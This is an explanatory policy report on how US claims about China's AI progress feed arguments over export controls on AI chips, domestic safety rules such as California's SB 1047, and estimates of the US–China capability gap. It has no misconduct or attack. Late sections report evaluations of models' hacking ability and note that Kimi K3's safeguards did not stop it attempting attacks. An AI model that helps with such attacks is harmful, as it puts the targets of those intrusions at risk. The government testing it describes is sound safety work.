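# How beliefs about Chinese AI shape US regulation and chip export policy

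## The rivalry, the chips and the rules

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people in Washington disagree about how close the Chinese systems are to the American ones. Their estimates matter for both domestic regulation and the trade in advanced chips. Lawmakers have to decide whether AI developers must test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, or meet other safety duties. Opponents of such rules often make the China argument, which is that burdening American developers would let China catch up or pull ahead. In the chip trade, officials and companies cite Chinese progress both as a reason to sell to China and as a reason to refuse.

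Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, those at or near the best general capability available at the time. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually stated in months.

### What the chips do

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, developers feed data through it, measure how good the outputs are, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. For the most advanced models, this takes large clusters of specialised chips, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It wrote that leading developers had increased the computing power, usually called compute,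 and the data behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade.

A model also needs compute each time someone uses it. How fast it answers depends on the speed of the chip's memory as well as its arithmetic, because the processor repeatedly fetches the model's weights as it produces an answer. The American company Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and can move 4.8 terabytes of data a second. Nvidia claims the H200 runs the language model Llama 2 up to twice as fast as its predecessor, the H100, and attributes this to the larger and faster memory. A country short of chips can therefore train fewer and smaller models, and serve fewer people with the models it has.

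A model's weights are the part worth guarding because anyone who copies them avoids the cost of training, whereas model designs are often public or can be reverse engineered. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and BIS does not require an export licence for the published weights.

### How the rules measure a chip

Under export controls, a company must get a licence from BIS before it sends listed goods to certain countries or users. The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it puts chips that do many short operations on the same scale as chips that do fewer long ones.

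Take the H200. In its datasheet Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with a footnote that the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero and doubles the headline speed. Officials leave that shortcut out of the count, under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and

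1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations, but each counts double, so its TPP is the same. A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H200's is a little over three times that. A weaker chip, with a TPP of 1,600 or more, also needs a licence if its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92.

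Exports that require a licence can still be approved, and much depends on the standard officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while case-by-case review has no default answer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

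### How the idea of a race took hold

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for AI. According to China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the plan aimed to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world generally in theory, technology and application by 2030. Its ambition to make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" drew attention abroad. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) pointed out that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any target.

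Americans soon used the plan to argue for government money and against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects early examples. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that if the United States limited technologies like facial recognition, its companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". The article argues that the industry oversold the race, and its author co-wrote the paper it is based on, so its examples probably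 lean that way. Still, Zuckerberg was making the full China argument four years before ChatGPT.

The belief that China could overtake the United States in AI gained official backing in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," its leaders wrote in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes the final report's forecast that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". The commissioners wanted more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

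### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed licence requirements on sales to China of advanced chips and certain equipment for making them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, BIS justified the controls by saying that such chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that China wants to use AI models trained on them to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

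Transformer reports a further motive for the controls, the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. This belief spread among Biden's officials after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The two motives imply different tests of success. If Chinese companies release excellent chatbots, the controls have failed to keep Chinese developers away from the frontier, but they could still be holding back the Chinese armed forces.

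In October 2023 BIS closed a gap in its 2022 thresholds. These had counted both a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could get below them by slowing only the data exchange. BIS replaced the data-exchange criterion with performance density, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries.

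In a public comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones, an objection that persisted long afterward. Officials replied that they shared the concern about controls that other countries do not match, and that they meant to keep theirs as focused as possible. The term for what the constituent feared is domestic substitution, in which Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, replace US chips in China.

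### The Diffusion Rule

By January 2025 officials had evidence that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres outside China. Controls on shipments to China do not by themselves prevent this practice, which is called remote access. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode from that month, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

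In its last days the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, then relaxed it to different degrees for different groups of countries. Buyers in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally get chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Most other countries could import small quantities freely and larger ones up to a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, with more for operators who accepted strict security measures. The existing restrictions on China and other countries under a US arms embargo did not change.

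The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Lennart Heim of RAND, a research institute, said on the podcast that this applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would cost at least $100 million in compute. He said no publicly available model had crossed that threshold. Open-weight models were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told his staff not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials promised a formal repeal and a replacement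 later. Also on 13 May, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting US chips train or run Chinese models.

The administration also wanted fewer rules at home. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. Preemption is a stronger measure, in which a federal act overrides or bars state laws on a given subject. Supporters say that one national standard, or none, is better for companies than fifty different ones, and many also cite competition with China. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

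### Five claims inside one

A statement such as "we are in a race with China, and China is close" contains at least five claims, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the others.

Testers can estimate how good Chinese models are now by giving them the same tasks as American models. Measuring how fast the gap is closing requires comparisons over time. A developer that stays eight months behind for three years has improved enormously without catching up, so one strong release is not enough to show how fast the gap is closing.

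Transformer gives several reasons to doubt that China is trying to reach AGI first. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading applications through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. The state has not gathered the country's compute into one place, which a serious national project would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American rivals. The government's plans and its handling of compute are decent evidence against a crash programme run from Beijing, but weaker evidence about what Chinese companies might achieve without state direction. The government could also change its plans or keep them secret.

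How much Chinese AI progress depends on US chips is partly a technical question and partly a forecast about Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, favours tighter controls because he thinks restricting chips can hold China back. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. They could agree on the size of the capability gap and still disagree about chip sales.

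Beliefs also differ about what China would do with a lead in AI. BIS expects it to use AI for military purposes and surveillance. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. For those who expect AGI soon, even a short lead might be decisive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks China's leaders treat AI as a tool for their economic, political and social goals over the next several years. If he is right, a lead of a few months matters much less, and the contest looks more like a competition for customers. Sacks has described victory that way, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

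Because people fill in these other claims differently, they can start from the same report of Chinese success and end with opposite policies.

| What "China is close" is meant to support | The reasoning | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety rules for US developers | The lead is too small to spend on compliance | The rules would cost US developers a meaningful amount of time, and Chinese developers carry no similar burden |
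| Tighter chip controls | A small lead needs protecting, and chips are what China lacks | Chinese progress depends on US chips, and officials can keep those chips out |
| Looser chip controls | China came close in spite of the controls, so they have failed | China would have come about as close without them |

Sacks made the first argument after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, saying that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei makes the second, and the controls he supports also hold back his company's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which has sales at stake, has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". That argument for looser controls does not depend on China being close.

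The first two policies are compatible, but the last two conflict. The size of the gap isn't enough to decide between those two, because that would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed.

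## How far behind Chinese AI is

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own results for its April 2026 model suggested a gap of about two months. That October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence gave the gap as 3% rather than as a length of time. The estimates differ mainly because the testers used different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

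### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths or programming problems, that testers give to many models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on this scale, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. American developers held the top score throughout.

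A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops at once. It is therefore near its lowest just after a big Chinese release. In December 2025, DeepSeek had just released a new model, but no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

The lag is also a backward-looking measure. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched an American model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while the best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not measure how long Zhipu would need to reach 60, which could be much longer if the best American models have just improved sharply.

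### Open models and Chinese models

Many published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. It found a four-month lag for January to May 2026.

These figures are for open-weight models, but they can easily be mistaken for China's lag because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. For example, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, uses Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models as its starting point for Chinese ones.

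Open models and Chinese models only partly overlap. Alibaba sells access to some of its strongest Qwen models without publishing their weights, so a comparison of open models leaves them out. Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published open models, which improve the results for open models but aren't evidence of Chinese progress. Epoch's estimates, which cover nearly the same period from 2023 to late 2025, put the average lag at three months for open models and seven for Chinese ones. American open models probably explain a good part of that difference, especially early on, when Chinese developers were furthest behind. By 2026 Chinese companies made the top open models, and the two comparisons had become more alike.

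The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Because a model's index score depends somewhat on which test results are included, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

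A third figure comes from the size of the gap in points. Open models trailed by an average of eight points in early 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, eight points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The same models and the same test results can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months.

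### What government testers found

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In the first, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at that point, but still behind the leading American models.

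In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it borrowed a method from exam research, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

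p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each field. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The eight-month estimate comes from matching DeepSeek's model to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

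The gap was very uneven across the tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software between programming languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

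GPT-5.5 scores close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, which narrows the measured gap between it and DeepSeek's model. The gap was wide on the puzzle set and PortBench, which are not public and so are hard to tune a model to. That fits the suspicion that tuning raised some of the DeepSeek model's scores on public tests. But the gap was just as wide on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from an existing university platform, so the model may instead be weaker at long or unfamiliar work. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, so that score is less certain.

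CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, so it is not neutral. But it settled on its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured hacking ability separately. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

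The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some of which a technically minded beginner could do and others of which need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than an American model seven months older that was never at the cyber frontier.

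UK AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about capabilities other than hacking, and says the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on other organisations' data, put open models four to eight months behind closed models in general capability.

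Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps in the same simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

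The testers also gave the models 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models turned an average of 20 into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none. On this benchmark, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two institutes did not convert their results into a lag in months, and they called the results preliminary because they had run only a few tests.

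In October 2026, Epoch AI published its own estimate for hacking. *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. Tom's Hardware later cited Epoch in reporting a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. If the article was referring to the October estimate, it presented a result about hacking as one about intelligence in general.

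### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it compares | Skills | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | General | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
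| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Five fields | April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The lowest estimates of the gap tend to come from developers, who choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. Moonshot published scores for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, but even on this selection the strongest American model, Claude Fable 5, usually won. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

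Independent tests that use public benchmarks have a related problem, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. Epoch says its own estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

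Tests may also underestimate Chinese models. Testers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers to keep private questions secret, and a poor installation can lower the scores, according to the LessWrong analysis. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Some of the smallest estimates of the gap are given as percentages rather than lengths of time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on the LiveBench benchmark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of about 3%. The analyst, Robert Lea, had put the gap at 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. He took the narrowing as a reason to doubt both the export controls and lasting American supremacy.

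But a few points near the top of a test can represent many months of work. CAISI found, for example, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was three points below GPT-5.5 on a competition mathematics test but eight months behind overall. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and Lea himself warned that such rankings shift.

On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the leading model and the top Chinese models apparently grew from six points to 18 between April and November 2026. On 30 April GPT-5.5 led with 60, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro had 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In late November Tom's Hardware listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47.

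Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, though, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests. The scores also depend on how the tests are weighted. In the June 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of the score to one benchmark, GDPval-AA, and only 4% to a measure of how well models avoid making things up. American models did improve sharply in the autumn, but the two sets of scores can't show how much of the wider gap is due to that. Tom's Hardware's estimate that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind is a forecast based largely on tighter access to chips and to American models' outputs.

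All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Epoch includes only models with enough public test results, and it notes that American laboratories sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or commercial reasons, so the true American lead is probably larger than the published one. But for someone seeking help with an attack, the lead may be smaller than it was in the Kimi K3 tests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for those tests, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

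Capability scores leave out price as well. UK AISI estimated that one run of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The saving was smaller against GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. CAISI found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and more expensive on the other two. The strongest Chinese models are no longer especially cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

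For many customers, a model that is months behind may still be good enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. This change can happen even if the lag stays the same, because once models are useful enough, the older generation is worth paying for too.

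### Computing power, money and people

The US and China are much further apart in computing power than in test scores. Epoch estimates that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025. Its estimates are more than four times as high for GPT-5 and more than 30 times as high for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch labels all three estimates speculative.

Epoch is more confident in its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, which took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. That is little more than a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on Epoch's index. Chinese developers have learned to build capable models with relatively little compute.

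The implications for export controls are less clear. If better methods can keep replacing chips, the controls will achieve little. But a follower can also save compute by copying what others have worked out, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Copying would help Chinese companies stay close to the leaders but not overtake them.

China's home-made chips don't yet close the gap in hardware. Tom's Hardware gives figures for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT:

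| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1 quadrillion | about 2 quadrillion | |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | | 35 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed per second | 4 TB | 4.8 TB | 19.2–22 TB |

Tom's Hardware gives the figure of 35 quadrillion for dense workloads but does not state the bit length, so its place in the 4-bit row is an assumption. On these numbers, Huawei's new chip has roughly the same memory as Nvidia's H200, announced in 2023, and half its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's current generation is far ahead of both. Huawei could make up for weaker chips by supplying more of them, but it would have to manufacture and connect very large numbers of them.

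*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines several other advantages that people attribute to China. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that the shortage of advanced chips and memory is what limits them.

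She also doubts that Chinese talent will return. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of those at American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries start with much the same online data, most of it Western.

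Qian's case is persuasive for the next year or two, the period she mainly has in mind. It is weaker over a decade, because China could build more chip factories and train more researchers in that time.

American AI companies' financial advantage reinforces the US lead in chips. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Lea thinks China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, because a price war among more than 1,100 language models keeps margins low. Low prices help Chinese models win users but leave the companies less to spend on their next training runs.

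### What China is aiming for

Beijing's AI+ Initiative and its 15th Five-Year Plan put much less weight on AGI than the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do.

Those who think Beijing mainly wants wide adoption of AI, such as Matt Sheehan, can point to its plans and the lack of a national project to pool chips. The state has also let companies publish the weights of their best models, which would be an odd choice if it believed a secret lead in AI would decide its contest with the United States. The company heads' statements are weaker evidence of what the state believes, and talk of AGI also helps companies attract researchers and investors.

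Supporters of the opposing view, that China seeks dominance, can cite the 2017 plan and the military aims that BIS attributes to China. Qian warns more generally that Americans often mistake ambitions in central policy documents for actual capabilities. The 2017 plan is good evidence that China's leaders want to be first, but not much evidence of whether they can be, or whether they think AGI is the way to get there.

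Wide adoption could itself lead to dominance. A country whose cheap models run in factories, offices and armed forces around the world would have a lot of influence even if its best model were eight months behind. On this view, the AI+ Initiative and the 2017 plan are consistent, and the disagreement is about what kind of lead Beijing thinks matters.

The shortage of chips makes China's intentions harder to infer from its behaviour. A government with no interest in a crash programme for AGI would not concentrate its compute, but a government that wanted such a programme might not either if it had too few chips to make it worthwhile. Beijing's choices would be better evidence of its intentions if advanced chips became plentiful, because it could then spread them across the economy, as its plans suggest, or give most of them to one or two laboratories.

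## California's safety-testing bill, 2024

Years before anyone measured the gap between American and Chinese language models, American technology companies were already warning that regulation would help China. They first made this argument against privacy and competition rules. When California's legislators took up a bill on AI safety testing in 2024, its opponents could reuse an argument that was already well practised.

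### Early uses of the argument

When Mark Zuckerberg spoke to the Senate in 2018 about falling behind Chinese competitors, he was discussing rules that would make companies get people's consent before using facial recognition on them. He had also prepared for a question about breaking up Facebook. An Associated Press photographer captured his notes, which read in part: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes them in its account of how the argument spread.

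Others soon made the same argument. In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google published a paper on the national security dangers of several antitrust bills. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill, saying the country was in a "global race with China to lead the world in AI". But President Biden had rejected the argument in his 2021 order on competition, which called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies.

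These warnings wrongly assumed that Chinese companies faced few rules of their own. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 article in the Navigating AI Risks newsletter, quotes Eric Schmidt as saying in an interview, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Chinese regulators' overhaul of the technology industry in 2021 reduced the market value of its companies by about $1 trillion, and from 2022 they required security assessments of the algorithms that recommend content to users. In July 2023 they added rules for generative AI. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials assessed it, according to Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Much of this regulation serves political control, and it is no substitute for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it still slows Chinese developers.

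### What senators heard

The Senate debated AI oversight before California did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on the subject that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony into themes. Three ideas recurred in the testimony: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies are building technology that carries American values and has to beat foreign rivals. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

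William Dally of Nvidia, for example, asked senators to balance concerns about national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, cautioned against copying China's "state-driven" regulation. Gupta described China as overregulated and Schmidt described its regulation as stopping nothing, but both concluded that America should regulate lightly.

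Leach argues that the industry's account of AI narrowed the choices senators were willing to consider. Her evidence shows that these ideas were circulating more clearly than it shows where senators got them. She quotes examples but does not count how often each theme appeared, and she has no record of what the senators believed beforehand. She also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her list of 21 identifies eight simply as industry representatives and five more as having partial or past ties to it.

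Politicians could worry about China without opposing regulation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, feared that if China leapt ahead, it would set the rules for AI, but he also said that "we've got to make sure there's safety and protection".

### What the bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. No public model had yet crossed the compute threshold, so the bill would have mainly affected the next generation. The Diffusion Rule later used the same threshold.

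The bill would have required developers to test these models for safety before releasing them, The Hill reported. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined to include mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Companies would also have needed to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This limit mattered to developers of open-weight models, who can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Companies supplying the computing power for such models would have had duties too, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the developers.

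### The campaign against it

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid concerns that it might hamper innovation. This objection is about cost and delay, and someone could raise it even if China had no AI industry.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their Assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written an essay against AI safety regulation in which he called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The firm invests in AI companies, so it had money at stake.

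The bill's backers said its provisions were workable and that California had to act because Congress had stalled. Elon Musk and Anthropic gave the bill cautious support. Anthropic's position is more informative because its head, Dario Amodei, took the rivalry with China very seriously. He had told the Senate in July 2023 that pausing American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Rejecting a pause because of China is consistent with accepting a testing requirement, since a pause halts development for everyone who obeys it, while testing might delay a release by weeks or months.

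*Regulate or Compete?* had offered a different answer a year earlier. It considered whether regulation would slow innovation, and concluded that even if it did, the American lead was large enough to absorb the delay. One reason it gave was that export controls would keep China from getting the chips it needed for the next generation of AI systems. That reason is now weaker, because Chinese developers went on to build much better models with the chips they had. The argument also depends on the size of the lead, so it weakens whenever the lead shrinks.

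### The veto

Despite the campaign against the bill, the Assembly passed it by 41 votes to nine on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

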